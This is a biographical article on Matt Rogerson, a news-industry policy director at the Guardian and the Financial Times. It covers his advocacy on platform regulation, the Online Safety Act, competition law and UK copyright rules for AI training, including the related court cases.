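# Matt Rogerson: news-industry policy director at the Guardian and the Financial Times

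## Who is Matt Rogerson, and how did AI enter his work?

Matt Rogerson is a British public policy director who represents news publishers in their dealings with governments and technology companies. Since September 2024 he has been director of global public policy and platform strategy at the Financial Times (FT). Before that he spent about a decade at Guardian Media Group, the Guardian's parent company.

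Rogerson is known mostly for his part in the British copyright debate over whether companies that build AI models may copy journalism, books and music without the owners' permission, and what they should pay if they do. He put the publishers' case to two House of Commons committees in February 2025 and has kept making it in interviews. *Who Pays for the Truth?*, in the newsletter Law What's Next (2026), introduced him as one of British publishing's "more prominent voices" on the subject. He is a professional advocate whose employers sell journalism and stand to lose income if the law lets AI companies use it without paying, so his accounts of events need checking against other people's.

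### Career

Most public information about Rogerson's career comes from two short biographies. One accompanies the UK government's March 2018 announcement, *Chair appointed to lead review of press sustainability in the UK*. The other is *Matt Rogerson*, a profile on the website of the International Institute of Communications, a forum where communications companies and regulators debate policy.

He started out as a parliamentary researcher for several Labour MPs. Neither biography includes their names or the dates. He then spent five years at Virgin Media, the broadband and cable television company, where he set up the public policy function. He worked on broadband policy and on the company's responses to the Digital Britain report (the government's 2009 plan for the communications industries) and to a later government review of the sector. He probably joined in about 2008, counting back from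 the start of his next job.

Rogerson joined Guardian Media Group in 2013. By March 2018 he was its head of public policy, covering press freedom, media plurality (how many separate owners and voices the news market has), digital advertising and the changing nature of digital news. The government's list of his duties at that time did not include AI. He later became director of public policy, the title given in *FT policy chief warns MPs watered-down copyright regime for AI* (Maher, 2025), but the date of the change is not public. He also ran the Guardian's internal and external communications and its live events team before moving to the FT.

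### What the job involves

A publisher's policy director argues the company's case to the people writing rules that affect it. When a government department publishes a set of options for consultation, the policy director is responsible for the company's written answer. The job can also involve giving evidence in public to parliamentary committees, which publish the transcripts. Rogerson has given evidence to committees in several parliaments, according to the International Institute of Communications.

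Much of the rest goes through joint bodies, where competitors agree on a shared demand. FIPP, an international trade association for magazine publishers, lists itself, the FT and Guardian News & Media as members of one such body, the Creative Rights in AI Coalition. In January 2025 the coalition asked the government to keep open the option of enforcing existing copyright law and requiring AI developers to disclose what they use. Rogerson asked MPs for the same thing a few weeks later. The FT was behind both requests, though a listener might have thought they came from separate sources.

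The FT has also attended closed government meetings. The UK government's *Copyright and AI technical working group* (2025) lists it at a ministerial roundtable on 16 September 2025 and at a session on technical standards on 25 November, which Google, Microsoft and the AI developer Anthropic also attended. The attendance lists name only organisations, so it is unknown whether Rogerson went himself.

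The second half of his FT title, "platform strategy", adds a commercial side to the role. Publishers use "platforms" to mean the large online services where people find news published by others, chiefly Google and Facebook. Rogerson's predecessor David Buttle, who left in March 2024, held almost the same title. AOP's *David Buttle*, a profile on a publishers' association website, describes his job as covering the FT's relations with big technology companies, governments and legislators. Buttle also led the newspaper's response to AI, "including licensing negotiations".

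Nobody has published an equivalent description of Rogerson's duties, but his comments suggest he is close to the same negotiations. *How the FT is approaching AI relationships* (Roush, 2026) reprints his answer to a question about future licensing deals with Google and Meta. He said that the FT had long-standing relationships with Google and that he would be surprised if the two were not discussing how those might evolve, but he knew of no conversations with Meta. The FT already had a contract with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to Digiday's *'The net is tightening' on AI scraping*, it signed in 2024 and was the first UK-based publisher to do so.

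Rogerson asks Parliament for rules that would strengthen publishers' position against technology companies, and he also helps manage the FT's relations with those companies. That gives him knowledge most witnesses lack. It also means that a change in the law could quite directly affect the price of the FT's next deal.

### The Cairncross Review

Rogerson has been concerned with platforms for much longer than with AI, and the best-documented early example is his part in the Cairncross Review. In March 2018 the culture secretary, Matt Hancock, appointed the economic journalist Frances Cairncross to examine whether high-quality journalism could continue to pay for itself. Rogerson joined her advisory panel. The News Media Association's *Government Announces Press Sustainability Review Panel* (2018) lists him among the publishers' representatives, and the UK government confirms his membership.

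Four of the panel's members came from newspaper publishers. The National Union of Journalists objected that none of them represented journalists, as HoldtheFrontPage, a news site for the regional press, reported at the time. The panel could only advise, and Cairncross issued the recommendations in her own name, so they can't be taken as Rogerson's view.

Her report came out in February 2019. The UK government's *Cairncross report recommends levelling of the playing field for UK journalism* cites an estimate that the number of full-time frontline journalists in the country had fallen from 23,000 in 2007 to 17,000. It also reports that Facebook and Google together took 54% of British online advertising revenue in 2017. Cairncross recommended codes of conduct to govern how platforms treat publishers, and asked for the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the competition regulator, to investigate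 online advertising.

Publishers needed the platforms to reach readers, and the platforms took much of the advertising money those readers generated. Rogerson later described AI as a continuation of this problem. He told MPs that the worst thing for a news publisher is for a platform to come between it and its readers, and that "we have had this for 20 years" (House of Commons, *Oral evidence*, 2025).

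### What an AI company does with a news story

An example helps explain why he makes that connection. Suppose the FT reports at noon that the Bank of England has cut interest rates.

Crawlers reach the page within minutes. A crawler is software that automatically visits web pages and copies their contents, a practice also called scraping. Search engines have run crawlers for decades to help people find pages. AI companies collect text by running crawlers themselves or buying from firms that do.

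The FT can list the crawlers it wants to keep out in a file called robots.txt, but the file doesn't block them. If a crawler's operator ignores it, the crawler will still get the article unless something else stops it, such as a paywall or a technical block. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, are working on a successor to robots.txt. Rogerson told MPs that their group had dropped the word "control" from its name because "everyone realised that it does not control scraping". The name now includes "preferences" instead.

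The copied article may then go into training, the process of building a model from very large amounts of text. The developer's software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model is good at predicting what comes next in a passage. The model retains mostly patterns, along with some facts and occasional stretches of wording. Training stops on a particular date, so if a model finished training in the spring, its training data can't include a rate cut from the following autumn.

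Now someone asks a chatbot what the Bank of England did today. Using a finished model to answer a request is called inference. On its own, the model would give an out-of-date answer or a guess, so the chatbot's operator adds a step called grounding or retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches the web, or a ready-made index of it, fetches the FT's article and perhaps two or three others, and feeds their text to the model along with the question. The model uses that text to write its answer. The user learns about the cut and the reasons for it in a few sentences, possibly with a link to the FT, and has little reason to click.

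Training and grounding affect a newspaper differently. A developer that has copied the archive for training can keep using that copy, while grounding needs a steady supply of new reporting and can produce answers that replace a visit to the newspaper's own site. Rogerson compared the model, for MPs, to an expensive car sitting on a driveway, with current material from publishers as the fuel that gets it onto the road. He said that Google and Microsoft sell AI developers access to their search indexes, and that none of the money reaches the publishers whose pages are indexed. He also complained that the government's consultation on AI and copyright concentrated on training and gave inference "very little airtime".

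### From the Guardian's own rules to government talks

Rogerson's first work on AI concerned how the Guardian itself should use it. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and by June 2023 the Guardian had published three principles for its use of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Rogerson co-chaired the internal working group that developed them, according to his profile from the International Institute of Communications. No other public source mentions his role, and such profiles are usually supplied by the person they describe. The profile still lists him as the group's current co-chair a few lines after recording his move to the FT, so part of the text is evidently older than the rest.

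One of the three principles dealt with copyright. Press Gazette reported in 2023 that the Guardian would choose its AI tools partly by how far they had taken such issues into account. The Guardian was a potential customer of AI companies as well as a source of their raw material. It had offered a paid data feed of its articles for several years, but the Guardian's Chris Moran told Press Gazette that no AI company had asked for it. Moran also noted that news featured "very significantly" in the large collections of crawled web pages. *The Guardian updates its AI policies around training, trust and in-house tools* recounts that the Guardian has since made AI training compulsory for its newsroom staff and begun building its own tools.

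According to his profile, Rogerson also led the creation of an industry group that works with the British government on AI and news, including what happens when people come across AI-generated news online. The profile doesn't name the group or give a date, so the claim is hard to check or assess.

A different set of talks, held by the Intellectual Property Office (IPO), the government's copyright and patents agency, on a voluntary code for AI and copyright, is better documented. British law lets people copy protected works for computer analysis without permission only for non-commercial research. After a consultation in 2021 and 2022, the IPO decided to extend that exception to commercial uses, with no way for owners to refuse by contract. The music and publishing industries protested, and the government dropped the plan. Wolters Kluwer's *UK's short-lived dream for a code of practice on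 genAI and copyright law* covers this history. The voluntary code was the next step.

The UK government's *The government's code of practice on copyright and AI* (2023) describes a plan to make licences for data mining easier to get while protecting rights holders. Signing up to the code would be voluntary, though ministers might consider legislation if the parties failed to agree. Meetings began on 5 June 2023 between AI companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and the image-generation company Stability AI, and rights holders, including the BBC, UK Music and the picture agency Getty Images, which was in a court dispute with Stability AI at the time.

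The talks failed, and in February 2024 ministers conceded in the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* that the group "will not be able to agree an effective voluntary code". A year later, Rogerson told MPs more bluntly that the roundtables were "collapsed by the technology companies", and that publishers then found that Microsoft had "a massive deal with the UK Government".

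In its account, the government blames no one. City AM's *AI code of conduct 'always doomed to fail' say UK lawyers* described an impasse between AI companies and rights holders, and quoted a lawyer who thought it had never been realistic to expect AI companies to produce such a code. That fits Rogerson's account but doesn't confirm it, because a lawyer's view of the AI companies' incentives doesn't show who ended the talks. There may be no better public evidence because, as Wolters Kluwer points out, participants met under rules that forbade them to reveal who had said what, and the IPO published no minutes or agendas. It is also unclear from Rogerson's phrase "we went through the IPO roundtables" whether he attended them or was speaking for publishers in general.

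There is some reason to be cautious about blaming one party for the failure to agree a code. Either side could accept that outcome more easily than a bad compromise. Without a code, the law stayed as it was, which is what publishers say they want, and AI companies avoided any new commitment to buy licences.

Ministers from the technology and culture departments then took over and promised to look for ways to let rights holders find out whether AI developers had used their work. Rogerson has said that "we" worked with officials on transparency measures under the Conservative government, and that he thought the measures were "pretty positive if you can get them right". The Conservatives lost office in July 2024, and he started at the FT two months later.

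## What did he argue about online platforms while at the Guardian?

At the Guardian, Rogerson argued that a few large platforms controlled how news reached readers and how much money it made, and that outsiders couldn't see how they did it. He wanted Parliament to pass two laws in response, one on online safety and one on competition. It passed both, but he left for the FT before either had changed much for publishers.

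### The BBC and the fight for attention

In one of his early complaints, on 25 November 2015, he told MPs reviewing the BBC's charter that the Guardian had set up editions in Australia and the United States expecting a commercial return, and that the BBC had then followed with its own advertising-funded news operations. He called it "the gorilla on your shoulder", according to the News Media Association's *GMG Calls for Transparency Over BBC Commercial Operations* (2015).

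His main objection was that outsiders could not see how much a BBC subsidiary, Global News Limited, paid for the journalism it bought from the part of the BBC funded by the licence fee. The subsidiary sold advertising around that journalism, so if it paid too little, British licence-fee payers were in effect subsidising a competitor for the Guardian's advertising. He also objected to the BBC producing cookery and motoring articles in Australia, since newspapers had traditionally used such articles to pay for hard news.

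Rogerson said the Guardian was "exceptionally supportive" of the BBC and the licence fee, but he thought the BBC had its eyes "on a different prize" from working with British newspapers. He said it saw Google and Facebook as its competitors for people's attention, so it had more reason to keep readers on its own site than to send them elsewhere. This was a rival's view of the BBC's motives, and the trade body's report includes no reply from the BBC.

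### The case against the platforms

Guardian Media Group set out its wider complaint in August 2019, as the CMA was beginning a study of digital advertising. Its submission, *GMG RESPONSE TO CMA STATEMENT OF SCOPE*, doesn't name Rogerson, so it shows the company's position, but not necessarily his.

The company's argument started from automated ad buying, which lets advertisers pay to reach a type of person on whatever site that person visits. Guardian readers also visit many sites where advertisers can reach them for less. Publishers therefore earn no premium for quality, and advertisers often don't know which sites they have paid for. The company cited an estimate that fraud cost advertisers $19 billion in 2018, or 9% of digital advertising spending.

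The Guardian asked for a standard record attached to every advertising transaction, so that people could trace where the money went. It also wanted a permanent regulator with legal powers to demand information and change how platforms behave, and preferred this approach to fines. Its model was broadband, where Ofcom, the communications regulator, had made BT open its network to competitors. The company conceded that "no media owner is owed a guaranteed share of advertising spend".

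In a passage on smart speakers, Guardian Media Group worried that software could turn published text into new audio without publishers knowing, which would leave them unable to enforce their copyright. The later argument about AI was similar.

Rogerson made a similar case in person to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 16 March 2021. In the transcript, *Freedom of expression online* (2021), he said that platforms profited "massively" from other people's content and from advertising while taking minimal responsibility for either. He added that their automated systems decided, in a "largely opaque way", who saw an article, which advertisements ran and at what price.

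Drawing on an academic who had appeared before the same committee, he then argued that people judge whether they have been treated fairly by comparing their treatment with other people's. Personalised feeds and confidential commercial data make that comparison very hard. A publisher whose traffic from Facebook halves can't easily tell whether its rivals lost as much. Rogerson therefore wanted the new laws to force platforms to disclose how they ranked content and how they reached commercial outcomes.

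He called online safety law and competition law the "yin and yang" of restoring order to the digital economy, but he would have started with competition law. He thought much online abuse came from a business model in which "division sells". He expected many of the harms to disappear, without Parliament having to regulate speech, if users could switch to other services and advertisers could see what they were funding.

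Lord Lipsey, a member of the committee, doubted it. Twitter had banned Donald Trump, who could have moved to Parler, a smaller network. If Parler had been ten times bigger and Twitter half the size, Lipsey said, Trump would have been just as powerful as before. Rogerson replied that advertisers would stop paying for outrage if they could see it, which didn't really answer the question. He came closer at the end of the session, when he suggested that Instagram's founders might have moderated their network differently if Facebook hadn't bought it, though he acknowledged that nobody will ever know.

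### How to keep news out of the safety rules

The government planned to give platforms a duty to protect users from harmful material, including some that was legal. News publishers feared that platforms would remove journalism as a precaution. The publishers all wanted an exemption, but at first they disagreed about how it should work.

In March 2021 Rogerson proposed that platforms should have no safety obligations over trusted news sources, and that the law should presume against blocking them. If someone complained about an article, the platform would notify the publisher, which could appeal under a clear timetable. Peter Wright of DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, wanted a "complete exemption" backed by penalties for any platform that breached it. He expected platforms facing heavy fines to set their algorithms to block doubtful articles before anyone saw them. Rogerson's proposal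 did not adequately address this problem, because a big story can move on within an hour or two and winning an appeal later would be little use.

By 21 October 2021 he had come round to Wright's view. He was now speaking for the News Media Association as well as the Guardian, before a joint parliamentary committee examining the draft Online Safety Bill. The draft left news publishers' content out of the duty of care but didn't stop platforms from removing it. In UK Parliament's *Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill* (2021), Rogerson called a positive duty to carry news and not to block it "really essential".

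His example was a Guardian article about climate change, based on an academic report. A fact-checker working with Facebook decided that the article hadn't explained a concept clearly enough for readers, and Facebook labelled it misleading or false. According to Rogerson, nobody spoke to the Guardian before Facebook added the label. Discussions began in October 2020, and a year later anyone who shared the article still saw the label. He didn't name the article or the fact-checker, and the committee didn't hear the fact-checker's side. Still, his account supports Wright's point about how slow an informal appeal could be.

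In October Rogerson presented a duty to carry news purely as a protection for journalism, but it would also have helped publishers commercially. In March he had discussed Australia's new bargaining code, which pushed Google and Facebook to pay for news. If talks failed, each side would make a final offer and an arbitrator would choose between them. Rogerson thought this worked on Google, which needs news in its search results, but much less well on Facebook, which "could live quite happily" without it. He then asked whether Facebook should be obliged to carry news. Such an obligation would remove Facebook's strongest bargaining position, the threat to drop news.

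Baroness Kidron, a member of the joint committee, said a bigger danger than mistaken removals was that a platform could change its algorithm and bury the news without anyone knowing. Rogerson agreed, comparing it to being let into a bar and never served. He was unimpressed by how Ofcom had described its future role, which sounded to him like "a jazz fusion band practice", and he wanted the regulator to have access to the algorithms.

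Gavin Millar QC, a media barrister on the same panel, thought the whole bill was "the wrong way round". The duty of care comes from negligence law, where it simply means not causing someone foreseeable harm. A platform that removes a post to protect one user may violate another user's right to speak, so the drafters had to keep qualifying a duty that didn't suit the problem. Millar wanted Parliament to name specific harms and say how platforms should deal with each, leaving crimes to the police and the courts. He also pointed out that he didn't share the other witnesses' "industry interest". His objection applies to everyone who posts online, while an exemption for recognised publishers solves the problem only for those publishers.

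Rogerson moved some way towards Millar's position when he appeared before the MPs scrutinising the bill on 26 May 2022. The bill still had a "legal but harmful" category, whose contents would be settled later. In the House of Commons' *Online Safety Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2022), he warned that platforms might catch journalism when they enforced this category. He said there would be less to worry about if the bill covered only illegal content. He also doubted that platforms could recognise journalism. He said specialist judges decide that question in court, but on a platform it would go to software and then probably to an outsourced call centre.

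### Was the exemption too wide?

Other witnesses worried that the protections would shelter propagandists. Poppy Wood of Reset.tech, which campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, told the MPs that the bill's layers of protection for journalism, news publishers and political speech left platforms unsure what to do. She was most critical of the clause on content "of democratic importance", which she expected to become "a major loophole for hate and disinformation".

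Alex Davies-Jones, the Labour spokeswoman, raised the same worry about news publishers. She said platforms had treated the Russian state broadcaster Russia Today as an approved source, and the bill would let it go on spreading disinformation. Rogerson replied that platforms had probably done this because Russia Today had held an Ofcom broadcasting licence. He didn't believe it would meet the bill's definition of a news publisher, and offered to write to her explaining why. He expected Ofcom's guidance and later court cases to keep bad actors out.

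He also argued that platforms could easily identify trusted publishers because they already did so. Google had a list of about 65,000 for Google News. But a year earlier he had told the Lords that organisations could register as news providers on search and social platforms "without any checks". The lists show that software can apply an exemption to thousands of publishers, but by his earlier account, being listed was poor evidence that a publisher deserved the exemption.

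### What the Online Safety Act did

The bill became law on 26 October 2023. By then the government had dropped the proposed duties on platforms over material that is legal but harmful to adults. The law still requires platforms to give adults tools to filter some of it, as MLex's *Major social media platforms face UK duties on content filters, user IDs* (2026) describes.

News publishers kept their exemption from the safety duties. Section 18 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* also requires the largest platforms to notify a recognised news publisher before acting against its content. The platform must give its reasons, allow reasonable time for a reply, consider the reply and explain its decision. It can act first if the content amounts to certain criminal offences or if leaving it up would expose the platform to legal liability, but it must then tell the publisher quickly and consider any request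 to reverse the decision.

This is much closer to what Rogerson described in March 2021 than to the duty he asked for that October. Adding a warning label counts as action under section 18, so Facebook would have had to contact the Guardian before labelling the climate article, but it could still have added the label after hearing the Guardian's objections. The section also doesn't require platforms to carry news. A platform has to follow the procedure if it demotes an article under its own content rules, but apparently not if it decides to show its users less news.

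Publishers also had to wait until July 2026, nearly three years after the Act passed, for Ofcom to open its consultation on the detailed rules (Ofcom, *Giving users more choice, control and trust in their online experience*, 2026). According to the law firm Wiggin (2026), Ofcom's draft would, among other things, expect platforms to have an effective way of identifying recognised news publishers. Ofcom lists Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat among the services covered. A platform can appeal against its inclusion, and the extra duties don't apply to it until the appeal is over.

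### The competition law

Parliament therefore dealt with the law on speech before the competition bill, though Rogerson had wanted the opposite order. He kept pressing for the competition bill. When the minister, Chris Philp, asked him about free speech at the May 2022 hearing, Rogerson replied that the bill would also "make a massive difference". Philp commended his "ingenuity" in getting it into the discussion.

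He had some official support by then. In April 2021 the government had asked the CMA and Ofcom how a code of conduct might govern dealings between platforms and publishers. Their advice, *Platforms and content providers, including news publishers* (2021), went to ministers that November and was published the following May. The regulators found that the biggest platforms were "must have" partners for publishers, while no single publisher was essential to a platform. A small change to an algorithm could greatly reduce a publisher's traffic and revenue. Publishers also had limited data about their own readers on the platforms and little control over how their brands appeared there.

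The regulators recommended a binding code that would entitle publishers to fair and reasonable payment and require more openness about algorithms. They preferred that publishers and platforms negotiate a price, with arbitration available if a platform broke the code and wouldn't offer acceptable terms.

The advice supported Rogerson's arguments about the imbalance of power and the lack of transparency. It was more cautious about payments because the CMA and Ofcom hadn't assessed whether the platforms' existing terms were fair. Rogerson had told the Lords that Google's payments in Australia were "significantly higher" than they would be in Britain, which had no mandatory code. The contracts are confidential, so outsiders can't check the comparison. He had also warned against relying on payment for content alone to save the news business, since publishers also needed changes to advertising,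 privacy rules and the 30% that Apple took from subscriptions.

The government accepted the plan for a binding code in May 2022, and Parliament passed the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act in 2024. The Act lets the CMA designate companies with lasting market power and set binding conduct requirements for each. It also includes a version of Australia's final-offer mechanism. *Broken News*, by the law firm Hausfeld, traces this provision to the regulators' advice. As the CMA explained in 2022, the British system is broader than Australia's because it can cover many digital markets besides news.

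The Act alone doesn't entitle any newspaper to payment. The CMA has to designate a platform and then write a requirement about payment, and it had done neither when Rogerson left the Guardian. Publishers were already worried about delay. In its response to the CMA's draft guidance, the News Media Association asked the regulator to say that a wait much longer than six months before the final-offer process could begin would not generally be reasonable.

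## What case did he make on AI and copyright, and what became of it?

Rogerson had been at the FT for about three months when the government proposed changing copyright law in favour of AI companies. He told MPs to leave the law alone and make the companies disclose what they copied. Ministers have since dropped their original plan, but they haven't created a duty to disclose, and the British courts haven't decided whether training on copyrighted work without permission is legal.

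### The law and the four options

Section 29A of Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 lets people copy works they have lawful access to for text and data mining, but only for non-commercial research, so a company training a product for sale can't rely on it. Section 28A allows temporary copies that are an essential part of a technical process. The centre-right think tank Onward, which wants a looser law, thinks section 28A might cover training but accepts that no court has tested this.

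In December 2024 the government consulted on four options:

- leave the law as it is;
- require AI companies to get a licence before training on copyrighted work;
- create a broad exception for commercial data mining;
- create a commercial exception with an opt-out, so that companies could use a work unless its owner had said no.

Ministers preferred the exception with an opt-out. Under that plan, an AI company could have trained on the FT's articles unless the FT had refused in a form that software could read. The government's conditions were that opting out had to work technically and that developers had to disclose more about the material they used.

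Rogerson thought ministers should also have checked whether companies were abusing the existing exception. He told MPs that academics had collected web videos for research and that the videos had then been used to train Llama, Meta's AI model. He called this the "laundering of IP". Onward also thinks the line between commercial and non-commercial research works badly, but because universities and the NHS routinely work with private companies, Onward would extend the exception to everyone.

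### Is the law clear, and has anyone broken it?

Rogerson gave evidence on 4 February 2025 to a joint session of the Commons culture and science committees. The MPs had also invited Google and OpenAI, but both declined because the consultation was still open, so no large AI developer was there to respond to him.

He complained that the consultation left out his preferred option, existing law plus transparency. He said there was "nothing wrong with UK copyright law" and that AI companies had clearly breached it. He cited Baroness Butler-Sloss, a retired judge, who he said had taken the same view in the House of Lords a week earlier.

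The technology industry has partly conceded the point about the law. Matthew Sinclair of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body, accepted at a Lords inquiry that December that developers make copies while building their models, and said this was why people thought an exception was needed (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). If the law already clearly allowed the copying, the industry would have little reason to ask for an exception.

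Sinclair's main argument, about the purpose of copyright, was that people learn from what they read without owing the author anything, and that AI models do the same. Viscount Colville, a committee member who works in television, replied that a model is a product its developer can sell. Lord Knight added that people usually pay for the books and newspapers they learn from.

It is harder to show that anyone has broken British law, because copyright law is national. If a developer copies an FT article in a Californian data centre, American law governs that copy. According to Onward, none of the most prominent language models are trained in Britain. Rogerson didn't tell the MPs where the copying he complained of had happened.

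This problem badly weakened the best-known British case, in which Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, for training an image generator on Getty's photographs. By the time of the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK and dropped that claim, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. It still claimed secondary infringement, arguing that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

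Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected that claim on 4 November 2025. According to the lawyer Montagnon, she later had wording added to the court's order clarifying that she had not ruled on the abandoned training claim. The law firm Paul Weiss concluded that the judgment gave "very little clarity" on whether training on copyrighted works is legal.

Smith allowed Getty to appeal over the meaning of "infringing copy", a question she described as "both novel and important", according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in late 2026 (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*). If Getty wins, companies that bring foreign-trained models into Britain could be liable, which would help publishers a great deal. But a win wouldn't settle whether training in Britain is legal, because Getty withdrew that part of its case.

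Rogerson therefore had good grounds for saying that Britain has no general copyright exception for commercial AI training. But no British court has gone as far as his claim that AI companies had clearly breached British law.

### What would transparency add?

Rogerson said publishers didn't need to see a model's internal workings, but "knowing the data that goes in is fairly basic stuff". To show how little they could see, he cited figures from MESA.AI, a company that builds AI search tools with publishers. It had found about 1,000 bots scraping some 3,000 publishers, with an average of 15 targeting each. Publishers didn't know who the bots were collecting data for.

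Dr Allison Gardner, one of the MPs, raised an objection from Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner for creators' rights. He had asked what use it was to know that a company was using your work if you couldn't do anything about it. Sajeeda Merali of the Professional Publishers Association, giving evidence alongside Rogerson, replied that disclosure was useful only with enforceable copyright and licensing.

The Getty case supports her answer. Getty's main claim failed because of where the training took place, so a list of the photographs in the training data wouldn't have changed that outcome. A disclosure rule would help British publishers more if it also covered where the copying happened, or if the law applied regardless of location.

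Vinous Ali, deputy director of the Startup Coalition, which represents about 4,000 young technology companies, told the MPs that small companies might be unable to afford detailed reporting and that Britain shouldn't demand more than the EU did. When the chair asked whether complete transparency about creative works was technically possible, Ali said it wasn't, but the other two witnesses on her panel, who both ran companies building rights-management tools, said it was.

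### Is American fair use settled?

AI companies often tell British politicians that Britain must compete with the United States, where the fair use doctrine can excuse unlicensed copying. Rogerson called the idea that American law was settled "misdirection", because no one had established that fair use covered either training or a model's output.

That was correct in February 2025, but American courts have since ruled partly for each side. In June 2025 a federal judge in California, William Alsup, ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a model on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic had stored more than seven million pirated copies, according to *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026).

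Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a settlement that a court approved in July 2026 (Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*). British publishers used the news to urge ministers to make AI companies buy licences (Koopman (2026), in *Anthropic payout piles pressure on UK ministers in AI copyright row*). The precedent was awkward for them because Anthropic was paying over how it had obtained the books, and the judge had sided with the company on training itself.

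Publishers got a more useful ruling on 29 September 2026, when the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. It was the first American appeal ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write short summaries of points in court judgments. Ross used those summaries to help train a competing research tool.

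The judges rejected Ross's fair use defence and called its use of the summaries "minimally transformative at best". Ross never showed the summaries to its customers, but that made little difference because it had used them to build a rival product, according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*.

The ruling fits Rogerson's complaint that AI products can substitute for the journalism they draw on. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, thinks companies developing generative AI should be worried by it (Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). But Ross's tool found passages in existing judgments and didn't write new text, so a chatbot company can argue that its case is different. The decision also binds only the federal courts in the Third Circuit's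 region. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the decision as a disservice to fair use. The law is still unsettled, as Rogerson said, which also means publishers can't assume they will win.

### Who would gain from an exception?

Rogerson was surprised to hear start-ups asking for a broad exception. He said it would give the government no way to favour a British company that paid taxes and employed people in the country, and would create "a free-for-all for large tech companies from anywhere in the world". He would have preferred ministers to bring small AI companies and publishers together to develop British models.

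He took encouragement from DeepSeek, the Chinese company that had just released a powerful model apparently built for much less money than its American rivals. He thought it showed that newcomers could still compete. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the science committee, interrupted to say that DeepSeek had trained on an existing model and breached copyright. It was therefore a poor example of what a small company could do while respecting the rules.

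Ali drew the opposite conclusion about start-ups. She told the Lords in December 2025 that licensing deals were mostly between large publishers and large model developers, for undisclosed sums that British start-ups couldn't match. A licensing rule could therefore protect the biggest AI companies from competition. James Smith of Human Native AI, which runs a marketplace for training data, gave some evidence to the contrary at the February hearing, where he described a very small British start-up that was buying licences.

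Onward argues more broadly that developers will go wherever the law suits them. If Britain insists on licences, they will train elsewhere, and British publishers will lose the investment. Onward thinks publishers would gain little income because models compete with each other and any single work adds little to a model. Sinclair said an exception would be worth £1 billion to £2 billion a year in AI investment, citing a study that his own trade body had commissioned.

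Onward is less convincing about news. It argues that AI output doesn't replace the original, because someone who wants to read an article still has to get hold of it. That may be true of a novel, but a chatbot that has just fetched a news story can often give readers the one fact they wanted from it.

Neither side gave the MPs good evidence about who would gain. As Rogerson said, a copyright exception would apply to Google on the same terms as to a start-up in Leeds. But Google can also train its models abroad or pay for licences, while the start-up may not be able to do either.

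### "They do not want to pay"

Onwurah asked Rogerson whether he expected AI companies to negotiate all these agreements individually. He replied that they could license articles directly or collectively, and offered to send her a list of the licensing officers for the whole UK press the next day. The Newspaper Licensing Agency already sold licences for the industry. He said the obstacle was that the companies "do not want to pay", not the number of people they would have to talk to.

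His answer works for newspapers, which are few and well organised, but less well for the rest of the web. Sinclair said that some models had been trained on billions of pages and that striking a deal with every page's owner was impossible. Smith, who wanted more licensing, told the MPs that each deal currently needed its own negotiation, contract and technical connection. He added that nobody had written AI training rights into contracts until about 18 months earlier, so many owners would have to clear those rights before selling them.

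Rogerson's accusation was also too sweeping. The FT had sold OpenAI the right to train on its journalism, as he had told the same MPs less than an hour earlier, so at least one large developer was willing to pay a publisher.

### The Kidron amendments

The week before the hearing, the House of Lords had added amendments by Baroness Kidron to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which otherwise had little to do with copyright. Maher reported that the amendments would have applied British copyright law to AI companies wherever they operated and made the companies reveal the names and owners of their crawlers. The Commons was due to vote the following week. Rogerson urged the MPs to support the amendments if they felt "like standing up for what is right".

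This didn't fit well with his claims that existing law was fine and that AI companies had plainly broken it. If both were true of models trained abroad, Parliament wouldn't have needed to extend the law to cover them. The amendments make more sense as an attempt to close the gap that later sank Getty's training claim.

Ali told the MPs that under the amendments, AI models "cannot even deploy into the UK", let alone be made there. This was an overstatement, since developers could have complied or bought licences, but some might have decided that Britain wasn't worth the trouble. Onward also argues that a law covering copying done abroad would conflict with the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. Rogerson saw the threat to market access as an advantage. He praised the EU for keeping out products that broke its rules, calling this the biggest disincentive to piracy.

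Parliament passed the bill in June 2025 without Kidron's provisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act instead required ministers to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI by 18 March 2026. Rogerson had told the MPs that in their position he would ask for a more detailed impact assessment, but there is no public evidence that his advice led to the requirement.

### What he said about AI itself

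Supporters of an exception often argued that AI would advance medicine, and their favourite example was AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Rogerson pointed out that AlphaFold relied on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive dating from 1971. He said that AlphaFold worked only in a narrow field and gave people "a false sense that AI will solve everything". He called AI "a probability machine" and said it didn't need the FT's full archive to cure cancer.

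At the end of the session he said that such models "just create material based on what they have consumed before" and could not replace journalists. Martin Wrigley, another MP, asked how copyright should deal with future systems that never stop learning. Rogerson joked that he would be Gary Marcus, a well-known AI sceptic, for a minute. He said people had promised AGI, meaning AI that matches humans across most kinds of mental work, and "we will see whether we get there", but he would deal with what was in front of him.

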